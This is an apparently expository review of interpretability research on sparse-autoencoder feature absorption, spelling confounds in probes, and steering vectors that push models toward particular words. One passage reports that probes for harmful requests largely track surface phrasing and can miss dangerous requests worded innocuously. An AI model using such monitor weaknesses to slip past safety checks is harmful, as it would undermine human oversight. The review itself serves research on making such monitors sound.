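Feature 1085's writing direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But on " short", feature 1085 was about five times as active as 6510 usually is on words with S, so it added about as much of the S direction to the hidden state as the missing feature 6510 would have.

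Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this S component. They set each feature to zero in turn and measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other 25. Removing feature 1085, the "short" feature, lowered this difference far more than removing any other feature. When they repeated the test after taking the S direction out of 1085's writing direction, the large effect disappeared, so the part of the feature that mattered for spelling was its S component.

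They call this feature absorption, and it happens because the autoencoder is trained to use few features at once. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The hidden state for another S-word such as "sun" contains $s$, while the state for "short" contains $s+w$. An autoencoder with one feature for $s$ and one for $w$ must activate both features on "short", with strengths that add up to 2.

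A cheaper arrangement uses these reading and writing vectors:

$$e_1 = s-w,\quad d_1=s,\qquad e_2=\sqrt{2}\,w,\quad d_2=\frac{s+w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

On "sun", the first feature has strength 1 and the second 0, which rebuilds $s$. On "short", the first has strength $1-1=0$ and the second $\sqrt{2}$, which rebuilds $s+w$ exactly. The total strength on "short" is about 1.41 instead of 2, so a penalty on total strength favours this solution. The first feature looks like an S detector but does not respond to "short", where the second feature represents the S as well.

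Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on artificial data with four known properties. When the properties occurred independently, it recovered all four. When one property occurred only in the presence of another, just as the word "short" always starts with S, it learned the arrangement described above.

A feature for a person or concept can also include spelling. In earlier work that Chanin and colleagues cite, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a first, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A concept vector for the physicist that uses such a direction therefore also represents the first letter of his name.

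### Measurements of absorption from 2026

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues counted tokens on which none of a letter's main features activated but the probe still identified the letter correctly. A single other feature, partly aligned with the probe's direction, also had to have by far the largest effect on spelling. They divided this count by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and the rate was higher in autoencoders with more features or fewer active at once. The measure misses cases in which several features share the letter or the main feature is weakened but still active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then copied the letter information to the position where the model produces its answer.

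In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) tried to reduce absorption by making each feature a group of up to six directions that switch on together. Training limits the number of active groups but does not penalize each direction within a group. On GPT-2, the rate of complete absorption of first letters was 8.7%, compared with 21.4% for the best standard autoencoder trained the same way. On Mistral-7B, it was 4.4%, compared with 17.0% for an existing autoencoder.

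Absorption also affects concepts other than letters. Dalili and Mahdavi tested ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and countries, in GPT-2. The average share absorbed was 46.4% in the best standard autoencoder design and 23.9% in theirs. But their autoencoder rebuilt hidden states slightly less well, and its automatic labels predicted activity less accurately (83.2%, against 86.3 to 88.4%).

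*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that the standard tests of autoencoders are noisier, and worse at separating good autoencoders from bad ones, than researchers had assumed. If this is true of absorption scores, small differences between designs mean little. The GPT-2 difference for first letters is still large enough to be meaningful, because it is almost 13 percentage points, while the scores varied by about 2 points or less across three training runs.

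Zhang and colleagues question whether features for single letters exist. They examined 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and, for each letter, took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. That feature matched the letter in only 5% of cases. Most were broader, and the one for b also responded to the programming terms "getBean" and "listBox". The broader features also tended to respond to tokens with the letter in second place, so the one for b is better described as "b near the start" than "starts with b".

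In one autoencoder, the feature for s missed 682 tokens that start with s. A feature for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them, and also on "estanding", which starts with e. Most other absorbing features responded to words or stems, often along with their translations, such as "home", Spanish "hogar" and Danish "hjem". All three of these words start with h, so the example doesn't show how much the feature depends on meaning rather than the first letter.

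Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption can come from overlapping properties as well as from one property that always implies another. They report that 99.99% of absorbing features were active on a set of tokens that neither contained the main feature's set nor fell entirely within it. A figure this high is almost guaranteed, because an absorbing feature is by definition active on tokens where the main feature is inactive. Better evidence is that half of the tokens that activated absorbing features didn't start with the main feature's letter, which a feature for a single word like "short" can't explain.

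### Reasoning features that respond to "wait"

A researcher checking a feature labelled "coffee" can think to try the word "coffin", which shares its first letters. Reasoning is more abstract, so it is harder to guess which words might activate a reasoning feature by themselves. Several research groups have looked for reasoning features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text. But step-by-step solutions also contain more words like "wait", "but" and "let", so this comparison would also pick out a feature for one of these words.

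Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, checked such features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text and found the tokens that activated each one most. They then inserted a few of these tokens into text without reasoning, at the front, at random places, in place of existing words, or together with the words that usually precede them. For each feature they computed

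$$d = \frac{\text{mean activation with insertions} - \text{mean activation without}}{\text{typical spread within the two groups}}$$

Depending on the combination, the insertions drove 45 to 90% of the features to some degree. This range includes small effects, because a feature counted as "weakly token-driven" at a $d$ of 0.2, where the activations with and without insertions still overlap by about 92%. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by its strongest response to any kind of insertion, which made it more likely that a feature would reach the threshold by chance. The range is therefore an upper estimate of how many features mainly follow particular tokens.

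For features that insertions didn't affect, another language model wrote text that activated them but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't activate them. No feature met all of the researchers' criteria for representing reasoning.

Those criteria are strict, because even a feature that tracked reconsideration might respond to "Wait, let me check" in a recipe, where the phrase is good evidence that someone is reconsidering a step. The insertions show that the words can be enough to activate a feature, but not that the reasoning contributes nothing. The paraphrases are stronger evidence, because the feature stops activating even though the reasoning is still there.

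Ma and colleagues also suggest why autoencoders might favour the words. In their simplified model, a hidden state contains a fixed cue $a\,v_1$, such as the word "wait", and a component $b\,g$ that varies with the phrasing of the reasoning and spreads over many dimensions. A sparsity penalty $\lambda$ shrinks each coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than that to zero. With $a=b=1$, $\lambda=0.2$ and 400 dimensions for the varying part, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.9. Each coordinate of the varying part is typically about 0.05, below the threshold of 0.1, so most become zero. Their bound limits the surviving share of that part's squared length to at most 5.4% on average.

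This argument assumes an ideal encoder with a perfect list of directions, and the numbers above are only illustrative. It still suggests why an autoencoder would isolate a token more easily than an abstract property with hundreds of possible wordings. The same argument could apply to "coff" and coffee, although coffee varies much less in wording than reasoning does.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

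If most features responded to particular tokens, changing every token in a sentence should replace most of its active features. Serbian is useful for testing this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, which correspond almost one to one. The two versions of a sentence have the same words in the same order but share no tokens.

For *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) wrote 30 sentences, a paraphrase of each and 30 unrelated sentences, and ran them all through five Gemma 3 models in both scripts. For each pair of texts, Karne divided the number of features active on both by the number active on at least one. Averaged over the models, this overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts, 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in one script, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. The table gives the results by model size, with the paraphrase figures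 averaged over the two scripts.

| Parameters | Same sentence, different scripts | Paraphrase, same script | Unrelated, different scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 27 billion | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, switching to a new script changed more features than paraphrasing did. In models with 4 billion parameters or more, paraphrasing changed more features, and the gap grew with model size. These results show that, at least in Gemma, autoencoder features are not generally tied to tokens. Because the effect reversed with size, findings about spelling in very small models may not hold in larger ones.

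Karne's results don't rule out features that respond to particular words. A Serbian sentence has the same words in Cyrillic as in Latin script, while a paraphrase replaces some of them. A feature for one word in either alphabet would therefore stay active when the script changes, but not when a paraphrase replaces that word. That would produce the pattern in the larger models, which Karne reads as evidence that features depend more on meaning than on spelling. The two versions even share their spelling in a sense, because each Latin letter has a Cyrillic counterpart and a model could learn the correspondence.

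When Karne changed both the script and the wording, the overlap was 0.47. This is the most convincing evidence for meaning, because the texts shared no tokens and fewer words, yet the overlap was well above 0.28. Paraphrases usually keep some words, though, so part of this overlap could come from word identity.

The test also provides little evidence about individual features. If two versions of a sentence activate the same number of features, an overlap of 0.58 means that about 27% of the features active on one are silent on the other. Some of those could be features like the one for "coff". Karne also looked only at the last token of each sentence, where a feature that was briefly active on a word fragment mid-sentence would usually not appear. To find such a feature, a researcher would have to compare activations on the first tokens of words that begin alike but mean different things.

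## What a probe shows when spelling predicts the answer

The researcher chooses which property a probe looks for, so nobody has to guess a label afterwards. But the probe can still predict that property from spelling, and a high score alone doesn't show whether it did.

### From accuracy to representation

Suppose a probe predicts from a model's hidden states whether a word is a noun. The usual argument that the model represents this property goes as follows:

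1. The probe predicts the property well on examples outside its training data.
2. It does so by using information about the property in the hidden states, not by memorizing an answer for each word.
3. Nothing else in the hidden states would predict the property equally well on these examples.
4. So the hidden states represent the property.

Whether the model uses the property for anything is a separate matter.

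A probe may memorize answers because hidden states make words easy to identify. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the input token from its hidden state, and the classifiers were highly accurate in the earliest layers. A probe that can identify "walk" can store the answer "verb" for it, an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). Spelling can confound the results even without memorization. If most nouns in the data share an ending, a probe can learn the ending and apply it correctly to words outside its training data.

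### Nouns in "-ness" and adjectives in "-ous"

Suppose a researcher collects 100 nouns, 90 of which end in "-ness", like "kindness", and 100 adjectives, 90 of which end in "-ous", like "famous". The other 20 are words like "mercy" and "tall". A probe that detects only the two endings classifies 180 words correctly and guesses on the other 20. If it gets half of those right, its overall accuracy is 95%, but its accuracy on words without the endings is 50%.

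Testing the plain words separately exposes this probe, but another probe could pass the test and still depend mostly on spelling. Suppose the hidden state is

$$h = g\,u + 2s\,w$$

where $u$ and $w$ have length 1 and are at right angles. The number $g$ is 1 for nouns and −1 for adjectives, while $s$ is 1 for "-ness", −1 for "-ous" and 0 for anything else. If the researcher trains only on words with the two endings, every noun sits at $u+2w$ and every adjective at the opposite point. A difference of means then points along $u+2w$, and so does a linear probe that leaves the widest possible gap between the classes.

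| Word | Actual class | Score along $u+2w$ | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| kindness | noun | 5 | noun |
| famous | adjective | −5 | adjective |
| mercy | noun | 1 | noun |
| tall | adjective | −1 | adjective |
| couscous | noun | −3 | adjective |

This probe classifies every plain word correctly but misclassifies "couscous". The conclusion that the hidden states represent word class happens to be true here, because $u$ represents it. But the direction the probe found mostly reflects word endings, so anyone who uses it as a "noun" direction will pick up spelling too.

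Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved more generally, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, that a linear probe can put weight on correlated information even when the property's own information is enough for perfect accuracy. A probe trained to maximize the margin between classes does this if the correlated information also separates the examples closest to the boundary.

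The proof also suggests a remedy. If the training data include "mercy" and "tall", these words lie closest to the boundary and have no ending that helps classify them, so the widest-gap probe points exactly along $u$. Including such words doesn't fix a difference-of-means probe. When half the words in each class have endings, it points along $u+w$ and still gets "couscous" wrong.

An accuracy score can't reveal the mistake if the test data contain nothing like "couscous". For autoencoder features, Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish between separating a concept from everything else in the available data and fitting it closely in the whole space. A feature can separate the concept perfectly in the available data while also covering large regions with no data.

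### Random labels and held-out words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one every time the word occurs, and trained a second probe on these labels. This probe can succeed only by identifying each word and storing its label. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

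On hidden states from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network could have reached nearly the same accuracy on the real labels by memorizing, so its high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

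Researchers still use control tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) used selectivity to track how 12 properties, including part of speech, emerge during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states that high selectivity means the representation genuinely encodes the property.

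When spelling predicts the answer, high selectivity doesn't show that a probe has learned more than spelling. Random labels break the link between endings and classes, so about half of the "-ness" words become "adjectives". A probe that detects only endings would score 95% on the real task and about 50% on the random one. Its selectivity of 45 points would look excellent, even though it had learned nothing about nouns beyond a suffix.

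The control score is also hard to attribute to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the score dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights, so it partly reflects how easily the hidden states reveal which word is present. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task isn't much like language, because in that task "love" must always be a noun or always a verb.

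Keeping test words out of the training data prevents memorization more directly. Related forms of a word have to go on the same side of the split, as in the English letter probes of Kaushal and Mahowald. But a probe trained on "kindness" can still use the shared ending to classify "sadness". To rule that out, a researcher has to hold out whole endings, for example by training on "-ness" and "-ous" and testing on "-ity" and "-ful", or on words with no suffix. The same applies to tokens, as with the probes that may have learned that "ing" ends in G.

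Examples and counterexamples should also match in length, as they do in Sato and Sasano's letter probes, and in frequency. Equal numbers of yes and no answers aren't enough. When Kaushal and Mahowald asked a probe whether one token's string occurs inside another's, half of the correct answers were yes, but a probe on random vectors still reached an F1 of 70, because strings like "en" occur inside many more tokens than strings like "emies". The probe on GPT-J's embeddings scored 86.6, so only the difference of about 17 points is evidence about the embeddings.

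### Giving a baseline only the letters

A more direct check is to train a classifier on the written words alone, with no access to the model. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score isn't evidence of anything beyond form.

Subtracting the two scores can mislead in the other direction, though. Suppose a hidden state represents part of speech only for words like "walk", where the word itself leaves the matter open. A probe on that state would do worse than a list of each word's usual class, although the state contains something the list lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore give one probe both the baseline $B$ and the hidden state $h$, give another only the baseline, and compare:

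$$\text{gain} = \text{score}(B, h) - \text{score}(B, 0)$$

A study that used the word's embedding as the baseline found that RoBERTa keeps the part-of-speech information missing from the embedding well into its deeper layers. Simply subtracting the baseline had made that information seem to fade.

Even this method needs suitable words. On a list of only "-ness" nouns and "-ous" adjectives, the letters alone give 100% accuracy, so the gain is zero however well the model represents nouns. Such a list can't distinguish the two explanations, which is possible only with words like "mercy", a noun without "-ness", and "couscous", a noun that ends in "-ous".

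Results from probes for harmful requests depend heavily on the examples used. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with over 98% accuracy, but simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%. The probes recognized at most 30.5% of the harmful requests in a collection they hadn't trained on. When the researchers made harmful prompts harmless by changing, for example, "bomb" to "bread", the probes still flagged 63 to 92% of them as harmful. Paraphrasing the harmless versions mostly fixed this, so the probes had evidently learned how the harmful prompts were phrased.

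Those results show what the probes learned but leave open what the hidden states contain. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on prompts where alarming words occur in both the harmful and harmless classes, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos kept related prompts in the same split, so the probes never saw a test prompt's counterpart in training. The table compares the probes with the best text-only classifier, which used strings of three to five characters. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

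| Test prompts | Letters only | Probes on four models |
|---|---|---|
| Same alarming words in both classes | 0.728 | 0.878 to 0.931 |
| Independent collection | 0.640 | 0.669 to 0.840 |

The hidden states clearly contain more information than a simple classifier can get from the letters. But on the independent collection, the probes' advantage over that classifier shrank to as little as 0.03 for one model, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

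Two other checks gave stronger evidence that probes pick up meaning. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict what capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes got all three parts of the answer right 60% of the time, compared with 36 to 39% for classifiers based on the text. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) measured which tokens contributed most to probes for relations between things, and found only a weak correlation (about 0.1) with the words typical of each relation.

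### Removing the ending and training again

A researcher can also remove the suspected form information from the hidden states and train a new probe on what remains. If the new probe can still identify nouns among held-out words, the hidden states must contain evidence about word class besides what the researcher removed.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted a property from a model's representations and measured how the model's predictions changed. This tests whether the predictions depend on the property, whereas retraining a probe after the deletion measures how much information about it is left. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with how much the predictions depended on it.

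Both tests depend on removing the right direction, which researchers usually try to identify with another probe. In the example with $u$ and $w$, a probe trained to tell "-ness" from "-ous" has the same training labels as one trained to tell nouns from adjectives, so it also learns $u+2w$. Removing that direction reduces every training word's vector to zero. A probe trained afterward can only guess, and the researcher might conclude that the model had represented only spelling, even though $u$ encoded word class perfectly.

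Kumar and colleagues proved that such damage can happen even when the two kinds of information start in separate coordinates. Removal can mix them, and repeating it enough times can erase everything. A probe's failure after removal is therefore weak evidence unless the ending's direction was estimated from words in which ending and class vary independently.

### Words in the stories behind 1,036 concept vectors

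Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest recent test of how much words contribute to concept vectors, in *From Stories to Features*. They built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as "admitting error" and "hiding error", in six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. For each side of each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories in five languages and ten genres. Each story was matched with one from the other side that had the same characters and starting situation. Each vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two sides' stories, leaving out the first 50 tokens of each story.

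The two sides differ in vocabulary even though they share a set-up. In the English stories, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. To measure such differences without using the models, Scherbakov and colleagues represented each English story by its words and word pairs, giving more weight to rarer ones. They subtracted one side's average from the other's and used the result to sort held-out stories.

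The median AUROC was 0.986, and 92% of the pairs exceeded 0.90. Removing 107 common function words barely changed the median (0.984), while shuffling the labels reduced the score to chance in the pairs tested. The concept vectors reached medians of 0.985 to 0.997 on held-out stories when built from 128 stories per side. The two tests used different mixes of languages, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the results show that sorting these stories well doesn't require a representation of the concept.

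Word counts did worst on opposing values and intentions that people can describe in the same terms, scoring 0.719 for egoism versus altruism and 0.834 for truthfulness versus lying. These two pairs, along with loyalty versus betrayal and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralization, were also among the 5% that needed the most stories to produce a stable vector. In general, pairs with more similar vocabulary needed more stories. Distinctive words may make the other vectors stabilize quickly, but subtle concepts could also produce both similar vocabulary and a weak signal in the hidden states.

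Scherbakov and colleagues tested the words' influence directly by replacing the 30 most distinctive words on each side of ten pairs with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place". They then rebuilt the vectors for one model, Qwen3-8B, from the English stories. In layer 21, eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original. The cosine was 0.91 for universalism and 0.78 for "utilitarian push". Replacing 60 randomly chosen words instead left every cosine at 0.98 or higher.

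They take this as a sign that the vectors capture the concept and not only its characteristic vocabulary. The result does show that most of these vectors don't depend on a few dozen words. But the thousands of remaining words may still separate the stories, and a vector made of many weak word cues would also change little if 60 words were replaced. The paper doesn't give the word-count scores after the replacement. The most persuasive case is self-preservation, where words alone scored only 0.62 without function words and the vector still had a cosine of 0.96.

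Tests across languages are better at excluding spelling. Vectors built without one of the five languages sorted stories in that language with a median AUROC of 0.997 to 0.999. Russian and Mandarin share almost no written forms with the other languages, so English letter strings can't be the whole explanation, though a median over all five languages could hide a weaker result for one of them. A probe that detected apologies instead of the intended concept would also pass this test, because people apologize in every language.

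### Why long stories dilute spelling

Averaging long, varied texts removes much of the form information that a short word list leaves behind. If "sorry" occurs once in each of those 39 stories, and a story has about 340 words, it makes up roughly one in 1,700 of all the words on its side of the comparison. In a list of four words, each makes up a quarter. The spelling of "sorry" therefore contributes hundreds of times less to the average over stories than it would to the average over the list. Attention can carry traces of a word to later positions, so the real dilution is smaller. The other telltale words, such as "admit", begin and end differently, so their letters don't add up to a common direction as the "-ness" in a list of nouns does.

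The scores of individual tokens fit this account. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues compared each token's score along a concept vector with how typical the nearby words were of either side. The correlation with the current word fell from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.075 at the output, while the correlation with the preceding words was 0.44 in layer 22. From layer 7 on, punctuation marks gave a clearer signal than content words, even though a comma's spelling has nothing to do with honesty or compassion. The score in the middle layers therefore reflects the preceding text much more than the current token, though that text includes words typical of one side.

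The vectors also needed far fewer stories to sort well than to settle on a reliable direction. With eight stories per side, they reached a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, but two vectors built from different stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. Vectors built from separate halves of the full set had a cosine of at least 0.994. Some of that agreement came from writing style, because vectors built separately from each of the two story-writing models had a cosine of only about 0.87. These results don't carry over to vectors built from lists of single words, where every example is one spelling and the hidden state comes from the word itself.

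### When form belongs to the category

One could reply that it is reasonable for a model to use word endings. English speakers who meet the invented word "florpness" will take it for a noun, and we wouldn't say they have confused spelling with grammar. The tokens that Kaushal and Mahowald's letter probe most confidently identified as containing an S included "socialists", "stocks" and "suggestions", all plurals. A representation of plural nouns that made no use of the final "-s" would leave out good evidence.

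The reply is convincing when the probe's label implies no more than the word's form supports, and when form still predicts category wherever people will use the probe. For a part-of-speech tagger that processes ordinary English, an occasional mistake on "couscous", a noun that ends like an adjective, hardly matters.

The probe's result is also convincing if other evidence, such as context, can override the ending. After "she cooked the", the hidden state for "couscous" should fall on the noun side of the probe's direction, despite its last three letters. If it falls on the adjective side while the model continues the sentence correctly with a verb, the model must be getting the word class from somewhere else, and the probe has found the ending rather than the word class.

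The reply fails for categories whose meaning can change while the wording stays the same, or the reverse. A request to kill a Python process is harmless, and a person can ask for something dangerous in polite, unremarkable words. Typical phrasing is only a clue for a probe meant to detect dangerous requests, and the people it is most important to detect have a reason to avoid that phrasing.

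## What steering moves when a direction carries a word as well as a concept

If a direction partly follows spelling, using it as a probe produces mistakes on words like "couscous". Steering with it adds the spelling part to the hidden state along with the concept, and the model may convert that part directly into a particular word.

### How a direction raises a word's score

Let $u_t$ be the unembedding's vector for token $t$, also called the token's output direction. Steering the final hidden state $h$ along $v$ with coefficient $\alpha$ changes the token's score to

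$$u_t\cdot(h+\alpha v) = u_t\cdot h + \alpha\,(u_t\cdot v)$$

The score therefore rises in proportion to the coefficient and to the dot product of $v$ with $u_t$. Softmax turns differences in score into ratios of probability, so for two tokens $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{p'_a}{p'_b} = \frac{p_a}{p_b}\;e^{\alpha\,(u_a-u_b)\cdot v}$$

If $v$ overlaps slightly more with one word than with another, that word's advantage grows exponentially with the coefficient.

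Suppose a vector is meant to make a model explain things by analogy. Its dot product is 3 with "Imagine", 2 with other words that often open an analogy, such as "Think" and "Picture", and 0 with all other words. Before steering, "Imagine" has a probability of 1% and the other analogy openings have a combined probability of 9%.

| Coefficient | "Imagine" | Other analogy openings | Everything else |
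|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 69% | 31% | 1% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Up to a coefficient of about 2, the whole group of openings becomes more likely, as it should if the vector represents analogy. Above that, the other openings lose probability to "Imagine", even though the vector is still raising their scores.

Researchers usually steer a middle layer. The added vector carries through to the end of the network, but it also changes what later layers compute, and the model rescales the final hidden state before the unembedding. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that as the coefficient grows, the output scores still converge to those the unembedding would give the rescaled steering vector alone. In that limit, the prompt has no influence. Because the rescaling also keeps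 the scores bounded, the favoured word's probability need not reach 100% in a real model.

The experiments covered 12 concepts and models of many sizes. As the steering coefficient rose, most words for a concept became more likely and then less likely, while a few kept becoming more likely. At a coefficient of 200, the most likely next words for "joy" included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". For "lying", they included "thieves" but also "truth".

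### "Imagine" in an analogy vector

*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) reports a case of one word taking over. Xu collected topics from questions people had asked online, such as how bar codes work, and wrote prompts asking for either a technical explanation or an analogy. The steering vector was the difference between the average hidden states at the last token of the two kinds of prompt.

With a steering coefficient of 1, Gemma-2-9B began its explanation of how two computers open a connection with "Imagine you want to have a conversation with someone across the room". With a coefficient of 2, it wrote "imagine" over and over. Xu says the looping starts above 2, but this example and the word counts come from a coefficient of exactly 2. The table gives the share of the vector's length along the output directions of six words.

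| Word | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine | 10.27% | 7.68% |
| think | 4.25% | 3.65% |
| analogy | 3.67% | 5.58% |
| like | 2.01% | 3.02% |
| similar | 1.49% | 2.59% |
| metaphor | 0.84% | 0.93% |

A share of 10.27% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.10, roughly six times the typical value for a random direction in Gemma's 3,584 dimensions.

To fix the looping, Xu subtracted the vector's projection onto the output direction of each word in a set $T$ of problematic words:

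$$v_{\text{clean}} = v - \sum_{t\in T}\frac{v\cdot u_t}{u_t\cdot u_t}\,u_t$$

This procedure, called orthogonalization, shortened the vector by only 1–5%, depending on the layer. At a coefficient of 2, uses of "imagine" fell from 37–40 to 3–6 in Gemma and from 4 to 1 in Llama, which Xu reports as drops of 92% and 75%. The 92% figure compares the lowest counts, 37 and 3, while the highest counts, 40 and 6, give 85%. The 75% figure reflects a difference of three uses.

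Removing a component with a cosine of 0.10 from a direction shortens it by only about 0.5%, because the squared lengths of perpendicular parts add. A component that small can still fill the output with one word if every other word overlaps less with the direction. The small loss of length therefore can't establish Xu's conclusion that the direction is 90–95% semantic.

The vector left after the subtraction can also contain plenty of information about word form. Llama has far more tokens than dimensions, so no steering vector can be at right angles to every token's output direction. At coefficients of 3 or more, the cleaned vector sometimes made the models loop on "Okay" or "picture" instead of "Imagine". "Picture" opens an analogy as "Imagine" does, so the subtraction may simply have moved the next-ranked word to the top. Later layers can also bring "Imagine" back by reacting to the rest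 of the vector. The subtraction doesn't target letters either, and even ablating a first-letter direction in GPT-J's embeddings rarely stopped that model from naming the letter.

A smaller problem is that the formula is exact only if the words' output directions are at right angles to each other. Suppose two of them have a cosine of 0.5 and the vector has a component of 0.1 along each. Subtracting both projections leaves −0.05 along each, so steering with the cleaned vector slightly suppresses both words.

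"Imagine" was probably not the only cause of the collapse. Xu used the cleaned vector throughout the main test, on 300 new topics, but Gemma's scores for analogy, fluency and relevance still fell together at coefficients of 1.5 and above.

At lower strengths, the cleaned vector seemed to affect the concept. Fifteen people rated the analogies in explanations of 30 topics on a scale of 1 to 5. Steered explanations averaged 3.16 and unsteered ones 1.32, while directly asking for an analogy gave 3.80. One steered text compared a credit report to a résumé, and another compared a dropped gun to a row of dominoes. A vector that only promoted a word would be unlikely to produce such comparisons. The original vector worked about as well at coefficients of 0.5 to 1, so a researcher who tested only that range would have had no reason to suspect a problem with "Imagine".

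### Replacing a vector with its words

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tested how much a word contributes to steering by supplying the word without the vector. They had trained their steering vectors by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector was most closely aligned with the token "To", with a cosine of 0.37. When they removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about 75% of the gain from steering, so most of what looked like better reasoning came from starting the answer with "To".

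In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest alignment was only 0.12, and the vector mainly promoted "Step". Adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector when the model always chose its most likely token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector did worse because it kept influencing the output after the first word.

A vector from an earlier layer can steer a behavior without pointing toward the words associated with it. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They computed a vector from layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and added it to a version of the model trained to reason, which then backtracked more. The vector had no significant positive overlap with the output directions of "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did overlap with those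 directions but steered less well.

The layer-10 vector had no such effect on the original Llama. This is good evidence that it doesn't directly raise the score of "wait", since a direct increase should have appeared in both models. However, Ward and colleagues measured success by counting "wait" and "hmm". They had checked these counts against judgments of backtracking by people and by another model, but random noise also produced more "wait", so the counts alone can't show what the vector represents.

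A related test keeps only the words a vector promotes. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, without the usual worked examples. The researchers used the unembedding to convert each vector into token scores, then built a new vector that reproduced the highest scores. Even when it reproduced the scores of the top 100 tokens, the new vector usually failed to make the model perform the task, so the original must have contained more than those scores.

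*AlgoTrace* (2025) repeated the test on vectors for steps in reasoning. The vectors rebuilt from their top words nearly always had weaker effects than the originals. The exception was a vector for comparing or verifying, whose top words were enough to increase the number of comparisons even more than the original vector did.

### Steering with a word's own embedding

*AutoLexSteer* comes close to testing what happens when a model is deliberately steered with a word and nothing else. For each of 15 target words, it subtracted the input embedding of a related word from that of the target, for example "treasury" from "bank", and added the result to layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B.

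They compared this with a vector built from lists of clues, as in a guessing game. One list, such as "money, finance, teller, account", points to "bank", while "money, finance, bonds, reserve" points to "treasury". The clue vector is the difference between the average hidden states after the two kinds of list. The table summarizes how the model completed three sentences when steered with each vector.

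| To be completed | Without steering | Embedding difference | Clue vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the government moved its reserves | the treasury | the "bank of the river", away from a flood | a bank |
| Where an ambulance took a man after a crash | a hospital | a hospital with "clinic staff" | a clinic |
| What a woman felt when a crowd laughed | shame | guilt, with some shame remaining | guilt about her own actions |

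In the first sentence, the embedding difference produced the word "bank", but not in the sense of a financial institution. This makes sense because both senses of the word share an input embedding. In the other two sentences, the target word appeared alongside the word it was meant to replace.

A judge model scored how clearly each continuation expressed the target, from 0 to 2. On openings that already suited the target, continuations steered with the embedding difference averaged 0.43, and those steered with the clue vector averaged 1.28. On unrelated openings, the embedding difference raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the text, by 1.42, compared with 0.08 for the clue vector.

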